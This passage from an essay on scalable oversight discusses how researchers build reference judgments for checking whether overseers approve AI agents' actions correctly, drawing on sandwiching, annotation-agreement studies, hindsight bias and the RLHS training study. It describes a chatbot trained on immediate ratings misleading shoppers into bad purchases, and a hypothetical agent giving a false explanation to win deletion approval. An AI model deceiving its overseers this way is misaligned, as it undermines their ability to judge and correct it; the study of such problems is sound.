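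Bowman and colleagues adopted the design but used existing answer keys instead of experts, which makes an experiment much cheaper. Their non-expert participants earned at least $20 an hour, and no specialist had to read what the participants wrote. They give expert accuracy as 90 percent on the exam questions and 93.5 percent on the stories, but both numbers come from earlier publications, and the first is a guess at what a committee of experts would score. The quality of an answer key still depends on how people wrote and checked it.

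GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows what careful checking involves. People who had doctorates or were working toward them wrote the questions. A second expert in the same field answered and criticized each question, and the writer revised it. Another expert then answered the revised version, and three skilled people from other fields tried it with full access to the web. The people from other fields scored 34 percent, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Random guessing would have scored 25 percent. The experts scored 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards.

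The gap between the two groups makes the questions suitable for a sandwiching experiment, because it means that the non-experts cannot simply look up the answers. But experts in the right field disagreed with the key on about a quarter of the questions, even after allowing for mistakes they recognized. The question's author may be right in most of these cases, having had longer to think about it. We cannot tell from the experts' score alone how many of the disagreements come from errors in the key.

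Later audits found that such errors can be common. Humanity's Last Exam is a 2025 collection of very hard questions that academics submitted from many fields. That year, the nonprofit research laboratory FutureHouse examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of them. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its collection of difficult problems written by mathematicians, to correct errors.

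Part of the problem may come from how researchers choose hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam screened submissions against leading AI models and kept the questions that the models failed. Suppose that 5 percent of submissions have a wrong answer key, that the models answer 80 percent of the others correctly, and that the models' answers never match a wrong key. The screen then keeps every question with a wrong key but only a fifth of the others, so questions with wrong keys make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19), or about 21 percent, of those kept. A researcher who keeps only the deference queries on which managers disagree with a panel would concentrate the panel's errors in the same way.

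Some questions span several fields, so no single expert can write the answer key. In the storage case, the engineer cannot tell whether the legal hold covers the volume, and the lawyer cannot tell whether a second copy exists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists only what they can rule out. Each of a question's K possible answers belongs to one specialist's field. The researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in that field is correct. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is.

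If the specialist says no, the researcher has one option that is certainly wrong, assuming the specialist is reliable. Someone who answers the question incorrectly will land on that option with probability 1/(K − 1), because the researcher chose it at random from the wrong ones. If q is the share of questions on which the answerer avoids the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

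With four options, someone who avoids the ruled-out option on 90 percent of questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. Yin and colleagues show that, for K options and an accuracy of A, this method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels as full answers would for an equally precise estimate, or about 3.9 times as many in this example. The method estimates how often overseers decide correctly across many queries, but it does not give a reference judgment for any one of them. It also doesn't help with yes-or-no queries, because ruling out one option settles the answer.

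### Judging when an agent should ask

A reference for deference queries has to cover decisions as well as facts. Pochampally built one for DelegationBench, a set of 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives a user's instruction, some context and one action proposed by an AI agent. The possible responses are to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three unpaid computer-science students who had not helped build the benchmark labeled every scenario independently, without seeing the AI models' responses or the intended answers. The students were not domain experts, though it isn't obvious which profession would have expertise in decisions such as whether an assistant may rearrange a user's calendar.

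All three students gave the same response in 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed in 70, and all three differed in 7. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.543 for acting versus any other response and 0.437 for the full set of four responses. The students therefore agreed more about whether the agent should go ahead than about what it should do instead, but both values are below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.67. Pochampally did not adjudicate the disagreements. The benchmark includes each student's labels, and Pochampally treats the majority label as an informed reference point, not as ground truth.

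Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same response as one student 52.7 percent of the time and as another 77.9 percent of the time. But the ranking of the ten AI models hardly depended on which student served as the reference, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. Labels like these can therefore support a claim that one model agrees with people more than another does, but not a claim that a model makes the right decision three times in four.

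Twelve of the scenarios deliberately leave out a fact that the agent needs. In one, the user asks the agent to move "the final report", and there are two files with that name. The ten models asked for the missing fact in all 600 trials of these scenarios. Most students asked for it in only 8 of the 12 scenarios. In 3 others most students chose to act, and in the last neither choice had a majority. The 3 majorities for acting look like errors in the reference answers, and a model that noticed the gap and asked about it would lose points.

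A method can also score well while ignoring what matters. To demonstrate this, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. The rule asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. Otherwise it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. It matched the majority answer on 69.1 percent of the scenarios that had one, which was better than eight of the ten models.

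To test whether a decision responds to the right things, the benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. That feature is whether the user requested the action, how high the stakes are, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. For example, one version moves a file to the Trash and the other deletes it permanently. The keyword rule changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models' rate of acting shifted in the intended direction in 22 to 34 pairs, depending on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students more than any other model, did not respond to higher stakes in any of the 12 pairs that tested them.

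A manager in a deference experiment could also do well by refusing every request that contains the word "delete". Researchers could catch this by giving managers pairs of queries that are identical except that the legal hold is in force in only one. Matched pairs also need checking, because the students' votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs. The design of the pairs may partly explain this, since a review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else. The students also gave agents more freedom than the models did. When the user had not asked for the action, the share of students' votes for acting fell from 80.6 to 52.8 percent, while every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. This could be a difference in values, because some people want an assistant to fix a calendar conflict it was only asked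 to find.

### Judging what an agent did under a written policy

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested whether a written policy makes such judgments easier. The test used tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it even though the policy forbids it. Im and a product manager at the same organization independently labeled 120 episodes. They saw the policy, the full conversation and a record of every change the agent made to the database, but not which model had acted or what any automated evaluator had concluded.

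| Question about the episode | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 74.2% | 0.306 |
| Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.477 |

The figures for policy compliance come from a second attempt. In the first round, the annotators agreed on only 65 percent of episodes. They then met, decided that an episode complies if its final state complies, even if the agent made and corrected mistakes along the way, and labeled the episodes again separately. Raw agreement rose by 9 points, but kappa stayed at 0.306 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63 percent. The new criterion also changed what the labels measured. An agent that breaks a rule and then repairs the damage now counts as compliant,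 but many companies would want to know that it broke the rule.

The annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes. They resolved all of these disagreements in a further meeting, recorded a reason for each decision, and left no item undefined. Im preserved the original labels, so other researchers can check what the adjudication changed. However, one of the two people who settled the disagreements had designed the study. The procedure also required an answer for every case, so it could not identify cases that had none.

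The labels were most useful for serious and clear failures. The annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which an agent had changed the database when it should not have. An AI model that judged the transcripts passed all 11, even when given the policy. On general policy compliance, the labels could not separate good evaluators from bad ones. A rule that calls every episode compliant would match the annotators on an estimated 68.8 percent of episodes, and none of the four automated evaluators did better. A panel can therefore be reliable on a smaller group of cases even when kappa for the whole set is low.

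### When experts disagree on principle

Discussion can settle a disagreement if an expert has missed a document or misread a policy, but it may not help if the experts disagree about what good work is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practicing on examples.

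Agreement was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those that risked punishing behavior linked to attention disorders.

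The psychiatrists agreed least on how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale. Another gave 170 responses a 4, including 163 that the first had rated a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. More broadly, the lenient psychiatrist asked first whether a response could hurt someone, while the strict one emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. The third psychiatrist cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help.

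Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches no clinician's judgment. A response with a 2 and a 4 gets a 3, although neither psychiatrist thinks it deserves one. If a senior colleague adjudicated and chose the 4, the reference would record a consensus that does not exist, and anyone who applied the stricter standard would appear to be mistaken. More raters would not help, because the majority would depend on which school of thought had more members on the panel.

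This argument is convincing when experts agree on the facts and still give different answers, but disagreement alone does not show that they agree on the facts. Three quarters of the myeloma disagreements that went to adjudication were equivalent answers or differences without clinical significance, which the researchers knew only because someone had reviewed them. Keeping every original answer as a legitimate point of view would have preserved slips and differences of wording along with real disputes.

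Even in the psychiatrists' case, part of the disagreement may come from the rating scale. If the instructions had said whether an explicit reminder was necessary, the two psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more often on that item. Whoever wrote the instructions would then have answered the value question, but the answer would be visible and another researcher could change it. The correlations could also be low partly because the responses were similar, since this measure falls when there is little real variation to detect. With only three psychiatrists, the study cannot show how common each outlook is in the profession.

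Adjudication is therefore best used to settle what the materials show, and the adjudicator should have to give a reason. If the lawyer says the hold covers the storage volume and the engineer says it does not, somebody can check the register. If they agree that it does, but the engineer thinks a missed backup would be worse than losing the records, no document can settle the matter, and the researcher should record a split along with both reasons. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, Forum AI instead refers deep disagreements to a larger group of experts and takes a majority vote if that group cannot agree. This always produces a label, which is convenient for training an automated judge, but a close vote about priorities shows only which priorities are more common among the experts.

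### Experts' values and the overseer's

A panel can also agree completely and still be wrong about what the overseer would want. Doctors, for example, know more about treatments than the patients who live with the results, but they can misjudge what those patients want. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) compared doctors' beliefs about patients' priorities with what patients said. Doctors believed that 71 percent of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 percent did. They also believed that 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59 percent did.

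These figures describe groups, so they do not measure how often a doctor misjudges an individual patient. But they show how a whole profession can err in the same direction. Three surgeons who all overestimate how much a patient wants to keep her breast would give the same recommendation, leaving nothing to adjudicate. None of the checks described so far would detect the error, because they all compare experts with one another.

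In the storage case, too, a panel of lawyers might unanimously refuse a deletion that the manager would approve because another missed backup would do her so much harm. If no company rule forbids the deletion, using the panel's answer as the reference would count her decision as wrong because her priorities differ from the panel's.

One way to avoid this is to write down the overseer's aims before any expert grades the result. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, which applied a version of sandwiching to website design. They first wrote a detailed description of what a user wanted, based on a real site. A user who could state only a vague request then worked with an AI system to produce a specification, and the score was the share of the original requirements that the specification met. An expert in this design judges whether the result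 matches the user's intent, not whether it is a good website. In one comparison, asking the user a structured series of small questions raised the score from 0.359 to 0.554. However, most of the users were simulated, and an AI model did most of the grading. Zhou and colleagues also knew each user's intent because they had written it, whereas they would have to learn a real manager's priorities from her.

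For a deference query, researchers can divide the work between the panel and the manager. The lawyers estimate the chance that the hold covers the volume and the chance that a court will ask for the records, and the engineers establish whether another copy exists. The manager rates how bad a missed backup and a loss of evidence would be, and says whether company rules forbid any option. The researcher then calculates which option has the lowest expected loss. Because people's ratings on a scale can be unstable, the researcher should also calculate how far the manager's ratings could move before the answer changed. With a 40 percent chance of a live hold and an expected loss of 100 points if it is live, she should approve only if she rates a missed backup at more than 40 points. If she is sure that her rating is far below 40, the exact number does not matter. If she hesitates between 35 and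 45, the experts cannot settle the question for her, and the researcher should not record either answer as wrong.

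## Judges given all the materials and unlimited time

The manager answered a short request on a busy evening. To build a reference judgment, researchers can collect the file tags, the hold register and the backup logs, and have someone decide with all of these records and no deadline. They can ask an independent judge who does not know what the manager decided, or they can show the manager what she was missing and ask her to decide again.

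The manager decides by her own values but may want her first answer to be right. An independent judge doesn't have that motive but brings different values. Either could misread the file, so the researcher should ask the judge to state the important facts before deciding.

### What more time can and cannot do

With enough time, a judge can learn what she is missing if the answer is somewhere in the materials. Suppose an AI agent changes a company's software and asks an engineer to approve the change. She has to understand what the change was for, how the surrounding code works and what the agent's tests cover, and she may have to read the record of everything the agent did, which could take two days. She only needs to decide whether this version is good enough and safe, not work out the best way to write the code. If the agent submits forty changes a day, nobody can spend two days on each.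 But a researcher can pick a few of the forty, pay for a two-day review of each, and use the results to score the quick approvals.

Some actions may have flaws so subtle that the engineer would miss them however long she looked. Her careful verdict would then be as wrong as her quick one, and the researcher would have no sign of the error. For a reference judgment, it matters whether a check is impossible or merely costs more than the whole project, because a researcher may be willing to pay for a very expensive check but gains nothing from a useless one. For most other purposes the difference does not matter, since nobody will carry out the check in either case.

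Unlimited reading often does not make up for a lack of skill. People who read QuALITY's stories without a time limit answer most of the questions correctly, but GPQA's non-experts got most of their questions wrong even though they could search the whole web. A manager who does not know what a legal hold requires may be in the same position. Researchers can test this by giving her a few practice queries with known answers and recording her decisions after ten minutes, an hour and a day. If her accuracy levels off well below the lawyers', more time will not help.

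### Labelers who read the whole book

Fiction is convenient for trying unlimited reading because most fluent readers have the necessary skill. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained AI models to summarize entire books. During training, the people who compared summaries saw only a passage, or a set of summaries of earlier passages, and judged how well the model had condensed it. These comparisons were quick, but they could not show whether the final summary was faithful to the book.

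To find that out, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-review site Goodreads, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and writing the summary over an hour more, so the 80 readings and summaries took more than 1,000 hours. Reading and summarizing one book took over 50 times as long as a single training task, and Wu and colleagues estimated that the time needed for 100,000 ordinary labels would have covered at most 2,000 books.

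The summaries of whole books received significantly lower ratings than the summaries of any of the smaller pieces. Errors in the pieces had accumulated, and a labeler who saw only one piece could not have noticed most of them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand, which the model summarized as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but a labeler who saw only the passage could easily accept the mistake.

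More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15 percent a 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the labelers' own. Labelers who had finished the book agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80 percent of the time. If each comparison was between two summaries, guessing would produce agreement half the time, so 80 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which asked for coverage, accuracy and coherence but left labelers to decide how much to value a summary that described larger themes, a question that reading the book could not settle.

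### Physicians who read the complete chart

Doctors have long reviewed the charts of patients who died in hospital to judge whether better care would have saved them. In the late 1990s, 13 practicing physicians reviewed 111 deaths in seven American veterans' hospitals in this way. Hayward and Hofer published estimates from the project in 2001, in a paper subtitled "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016), Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues reanalyzed the American reviews together with reviews of 191 British deaths by 22 hospital consultants. The reviewers followed a form that led them through the parts of the chart. They also had a day or more of training, intended to ensure that any remaining disagreements were differences of opinion rather than the result of overlooked pages.

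The reviewers still disagreed a great deal. The reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases, was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British. In the British data, consistently strict or lenient reviewers accounted for only 14 percent of the variation, while 58 percent was unpredictable. A reviewer might take an unusual view of a particular chart, or might have rated the same chart differently on another day.

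Averaging several independent reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r at 0.25, averaging two reviews gives a reliability of 0.4, and averaging three gives 0.5. Reaching 0.8, the figure Manaseki-Holland and colleagues give for a decision about an individual death, takes 12. One judge with the complete file is therefore a weak reference for questions of this kind, and a researcher who hires twelve is again paying for a panel. These two sets of reviews are not unusual. *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates*, a systematic review of 23 studies published between 1985 and 2017, reports kappa values for a single review as low as 0.10.

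A noisy judge is especially misleading about rare events. The American physicians called the death probably or definitely preventable in 8.6 percent of their reviews. After adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that a typical reviewer would put fewer than 1 percent of deaths in those categories. When few deaths are really preventable, most of the high ratings are due to chance. Similarly, if managers rarely make bad decisions, many of a single judge's "bad" ratings may be mistakes.

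Agreement is low largely because reviewers must judge what would have happened with better care, and a chart records only what did happen. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible, but the assessment of their preventability is not*, a hospital committee reviewed the same records twice. Its members were fairly consistent about whether the patient's care had caused harm, but much less so about whether anyone could have prevented it. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest asking reviewers how good the care was instead of whether the harm was preventable. For a deference query, a judge can establish from the register whether the hold covers the volume. Estimating the chance that a court will ask for the records is more like judging preventability, so researchers should ask for that estimate separately and expect more disagreement.

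Some reviews make it easier for judges to fill gaps in the file. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 experienced doctors reviewed charts in English hospitals with which they had no previous connection. They worked on site, so they could ask for a laboratory report missing from the record. If a death seemed at all avoidable, they discussed it with an expert reviewer. This could correct deaths wrongly judged avoidable, but it could not catch avoidable deaths that the first doctor had missed. A researcher who has a second judge check only the manager's apparent mistakes would introduce the same imbalance.

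### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

A complete file usually includes the outcome, and knowing the outcome affects how people judge everything before it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, collected 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anesthesia, some temporarily and some permanently. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

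The care in each pair was the same, but the severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a similar effect among 62 doctors who supervise trainees in the Netherlands. The supervisors read six short cases that differed only in the last sentence. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because of an undiagnosed clot. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when things went well and 5.25 when they went badly.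 Since 6 is the lowest passing grade, the last sentence moved the average from a pass to a fail.

The supervisors also wrote comments, about 97 percent of which concerned the trainee's reasoning and not the result. So a researcher who asks judges to explain their verdicts may not see that the outcome influenced them. A judge may sincerely write that the manager should have called the lawyers, but would not have thought of it if the court had never asked for the records.

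Telling judges to disregard the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to evaluate decisions about medical matters and gambles, and made sure they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. People rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when it turned out well. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but they counted them anyway. Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad result may bring to mind the arguments against the decision.

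*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of an earlier experiment, uses a case that shows how little the outcome should matter when judging a decision. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that relieves his pain and raises his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. If survivors live to 70 on average, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15, or 13.8, expected years of life, compared with 10 without it. That calculation is the same whether judges are then told that the operation succeeded or failed.

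Outcomes may influence judges less when the quality of the decision is obvious. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered the ratings in three. The exception was a headache case that the researchers had written as an example of excellent care. One case is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, outcomes most influence judgments of debatable decisions, which are the ones researchers most need a judge for.

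These experiments asked people to grade somebody else's decision. A judge who makes the decision afresh cannot blame anyone for the result, but is still open to hindsight bias. This bias is well documented, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found over 800 published articles about it. It can even affect how experts read raw evidence. Radiologists interpret chest x-rays differently when they know what happened to the patient, according to AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety website of a US government agency. The site recommends withholding the outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes.

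### What the judge should not see

"All the materials" therefore has to mean everything that bears on the decision and was true when the manager made it. The date on a document is not a reliable guide, because a letter written afterwards can contain a fact that was already true. In the storage case, the researcher might sort the file like this:

| Material | Show it to the judge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
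| The hold register as it stood that night | Yes | It shows whether the hold was in force |
| A letter from the next day saying the lawyers had lifted the hold a week earlier | Only the fact that they had lifted it, and the date | The rest may reveal what happened to the volume |
| A later request from the court for the records | No | It is the outcome |
| The manager's answer | No | The judge may drift toward it |
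| The agent's explanation | No, but show any facts in it that the researchers have confirmed | A misleading explanation could mislead the judge too |

Withholding the agent's explanation from the judge matters most when the researcher wants to test that explanation. If the agent falsely claims that a second copy exists, and the manager and the judge both believe it, both will approve the deletion and the explanation will appear to have worked. Giving the judge more time to study the explanation would not necessarily expose the error.

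Judges can also infer the outcome from how researchers chose the cases. The chart reviewers knew that every patient in their sample had died, and editing the charts could not have hidden this. A judge who receives only deletions that ended in a lawsuit will soon guess that they ended badly. The researcher should mix these with deletions that caused no trouble and with deletion requests that managers refused.

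### Voters who see everything and choose again

A careful independent judge may still care less about tonight's backup than the manager does. Political scientists faced a similar problem in judging whether citizens vote well. An expert can say what the candidates stand for, but cannot decide for a voter which policies she should want. In 1997, Richard Lau and David Redlawsk proposed a standard they called correct voting. A vote is correct if the voter chose the candidate she would have chosen with full information.

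*An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) describes how the original experiments measured correct voting. Participants followed a mock presidential campaign and voted. The experimenters then gave them complete information about two of the candidates and asked whether they would keep their vote or switch. About two-thirds kept their vote, which counted as voting correctly.

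The method is attractive because no expert had to say which candidate was better. About two-thirds of the participants kept their vote when they saw the rest of the evidence, and about a third changed their minds. A coin toss would have matched a participant's informed choice about half the time, so the result is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Those who kept their vote may have been right the first time, may have misunderstood the new information, or may not have wanted to switch.

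### A measure built from the voter's own priorities

Giving people complete information takes a lot of time in the laboratory, and researchers can hardly do it after a real election. Lau and Redlawsk therefore devised a second measure that works with an ordinary survey. It requires three things:

1. what the voter wants on each issue;
2. how important each issue is to her;
3. where the candidates actually stand, according to experts.

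The researcher combines these to find the candidate who suits the voter best, and counts her vote as correct if she chose that candidate. "Issues" here includes party loyalty, candidates' personalities and the sitting president's performance. If the voter considers an issue for one candidate, the researcher considers it for all of them.

Suppose a voter wants lower taxes and more money for schools, and gives taxes a weight of 3 and schools a weight of 1. According to the experts, one candidate would cut both taxes and school budgets, and the other would raise both. Counting agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1, the tax-cutting candidate scores 3 − 1, or 2, and the rival scores −2. If she voted for the rival because an advertisement said the rival would cut taxes, her vote counts as incorrect. The measure uses her priorities, even if the experts all think schools are more important.

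In the experiments, the second measure correlated with the first at about 0.61, and the two agreed in over 74 percent of cases. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement could be due to chance. If both measures counted two-thirds of the votes as correct, they would agree about 56 percent of the time by chance alone, and 74 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.4. The measures disagreed in about a quarter of cases, and the overall figures are not enough to determine which was wrong. Some voters may have stuck to a poor choice, while others may have cared about something missing from the list of issues.

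Lau and Redlawsk also checked the survey measure against real elections. They expected more correct votes when there were only two serious candidates, when the candidates were further apart, and when they had similar resources to get their message across. Lau and colleagues report that the data strongly supported all three expectations. This is evidence that the measure reflects how hard the choice was, but it cannot show that the verdict on any individual vote is right.

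For deference queries, the second measure corresponds to dividing the work between a panel and the manager, which avoids asking her to overrule herself. But a calculation can miss something she would have noticed by looking at the whole case, so it is worth comparing its result with her second decision on at least a sample of queries.

### Standing by the first answer

Someone who has approved a deletion may read the hold register looking for reasons she was right. She may also approve it again to avoid looking careless. Either would make a keep-or-switch measure overstate her accuracy, because it counts every repeated answer as correct.

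This pull is hard to detect from repeated answers alone. The Dutch supervisors scored each trainee again after writing their comments, and the scores did not change significantly. They may have been loyal to their first scores, but they had no new facts, so even an open-minded supervisor would have had little reason to change. The hospital committee, however, found more cases of harm when it reviewed the same records again. People can change their judgments without new information, so a change that follows new information does not prove that the information caused it.

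An experimenter can separate these effects by assigning managers at random to three groups. Here are some invented results for a case in which the hold is in force:

| Group of 100 managers | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| See the bare request, answer, then see everything | 80 approve | 72 refuse |
| See everything before they answer at all | None | 90 refuse |
| See the bare request, answer, then see it again a day later | 80 approve | 22 refuse, after 8 managers changed their answer |

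The difference between 90 and 72 refusals estimates the effect of having answered first. The third group shows how many managers would change their answer without learning anything. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, because an experimenter who looked only at the 80 managers who first approved would be comparing people inclined to approve with a group that includes people who were not.

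This group estimate shows that about 18 of the 100 repeated decisions are approvals that a fresh look would have turned into refusals, but it doesn't identify which 18. Group results are enough for some purposes. For example, an experimenter can test whether an explanation brings managers closer to informed decisions by comparing the share who refuse after the explanation with the share who refuse after seeing everything, and nobody needs to answer twice. But she has to compare the shares separately for each query, because managers could refuse the right number of deletions overall and still refuse the wrong ones.

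The experimenter can also weaken the pull itself. She can keep the first answer private and tell managers in advance that a change of mind will not count against them. She can put a day and several unrelated queries between the two decisions. Or she can change the names and minor details so that the second query looks new, which works only if the changes do not affect the right answer. Somebody else should check that. Asking managers for their priorities before the first decision also helps, because they cannot then adjust those priorities to justify their first answer.

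### Feedback after simulated consequences

Another approach shows people what follows from a decision instead of the facts behind it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, were concerned with AI advisers that learn from users' ratings. A user who rates advice right after the conversation has to predict how well it will turn out, and the adviser can raise that prediction by exaggerating. In simplified form, they compare two values:

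V_foresight = Σ b(s) · U(s)

V_hindsight = Σ w(s) · U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well things can be expected to go for the user from there. After the conversation, the user assigns s a probability b(s), which the adviser has influenced. A separate simulation, the world model, assigns s a probability w(s). If the world model does not take the conversation as input, nothing the adviser says there can change w(s), so the adviser gains nothing by making the user too optimistic.

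In training, a simulated user acts on the advice, the world model generates a consequence, and an evaluator sees the consequence and rates the advice. In most of the work, a language model played both the user and the evaluator, but Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people. Each participant had to shop for something with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from a chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot. Buyers then found out whether the product had the feature, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers made a second decision about whether to keep the product or return it.

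| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the reveal, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the reveal | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Before the reveal, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was leading many of them into bad purchases. This is a good reason not to use satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that it helped.

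The returns also suggest that people give up a first decision when the evidence against it is clear enough. A television either has 8K resolution or does not, so the requirement is hard to reinterpret. A manager who reads a long hold register can more easily persuade herself that she was right.

The television in the shop lacked the feature before anyone bought it, so the later reveal gave buyers a fact that a fully informed buyer would have had. It was not really the kind of outcome that misled the anesthesiologists. In the storage case, seeing how things turn out is different from learning the facts behind the decision. A judge who sees a simulation in which the court never asks for the records will think the approval was fine, even if the hold is in force.

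Averaging over many simulations removes this problem. If the simulation is based on what the agent knows, the hold is in force in about 40 of 100 simulated nights and the court asks for the records in about 20. The loss is 200 points on each of those 20 nights, so the average loss over all 100 is 40, the same as the expected loss calculated from the agent's facts. Unlike a judge who saw only one night, a judge who rated each night separately and averaged the ratings would come close to a decision made beforehand with that information.

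Liang and colleagues argue that their method works for training even if the world model is the AI's own and contains mistakes, because the adviser still has no incentive to distort it. But those mistakes matter a great deal for a reference judgment. If the agent wrongly believes that the hold has expired and its own model simulates the nights, none of the simulations will include a demand from the court. Everyone who sees them will approve the deletion, and the reference judgment will repeat the agent's mistake. A researcher should therefore build the simulation from independently checked facts.

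The shopping experiment also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so it could not show whether they had missed a good product. A simulation can show what would have happened under both answers. The manager could compare simulations in which she deletes the volume with simulations in which she refuses and tonight's backup fails.

### Both forms in the storage case

The researcher might ask an operations manager from another company to judge the request independently. The judge receives the file tags, the list of backup copies and the hold register as they stood that night, and can ask for anything that is missing. A lawyer first writes a short note on what the hold covers, because the judge may have the same skill gap as the manager. The judge also receives the manager's ratings of the possible losses, made before she saw the request, so that the answer doesn't reflect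 the judge's own priorities. Because the hold is in force, the judge should refuse the request.

The experiment has to block the deletion so that the manager can decide a second time. A day later, the researcher shows her the same materials and the lawyer's note, asks her what the hold covers, and asks her to decide again as if she had never answered. If she now refuses and can explain why, her first approval came from missing information, and the researcher can use her second decision as the reference judgment.

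If she approves again but cannot say what the hold covers, she still has a skill gap, and her answer is not a full-information decision. If she understands the hold and had put a missed backup at 150 points, her approval may simply reflect her own values. If she understands it but had put a missed backup at 2, her approval conflicts with her own figures. She may be standing by her first decision, or the figures may have been wrong. The researcher can show her the conflict and ask whether she wants to change her decision or her figures. If she cannot say, the case has no settled answer, and the researcher should not use it to score anyone's explanation.

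## Reading tests with passages hidden from the judge

Checking a manager's understanding and priorities takes work in every case. Reading tests avoid this work because careful readers settle the answers before the experiment begins. In the hidden-passage design, researchers show a story to one or two advisers and hide it from a judge, who has to answer a question about it from what the advisers say. The judge, who can be a person or an AI model, stands in for the overseer, and the researchers score the judge's answers. In the storage case, the story would be the hold register, the adviser would be the agent, and the question would be whether the hold covers the volume.

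### How QuALITY gets its answers

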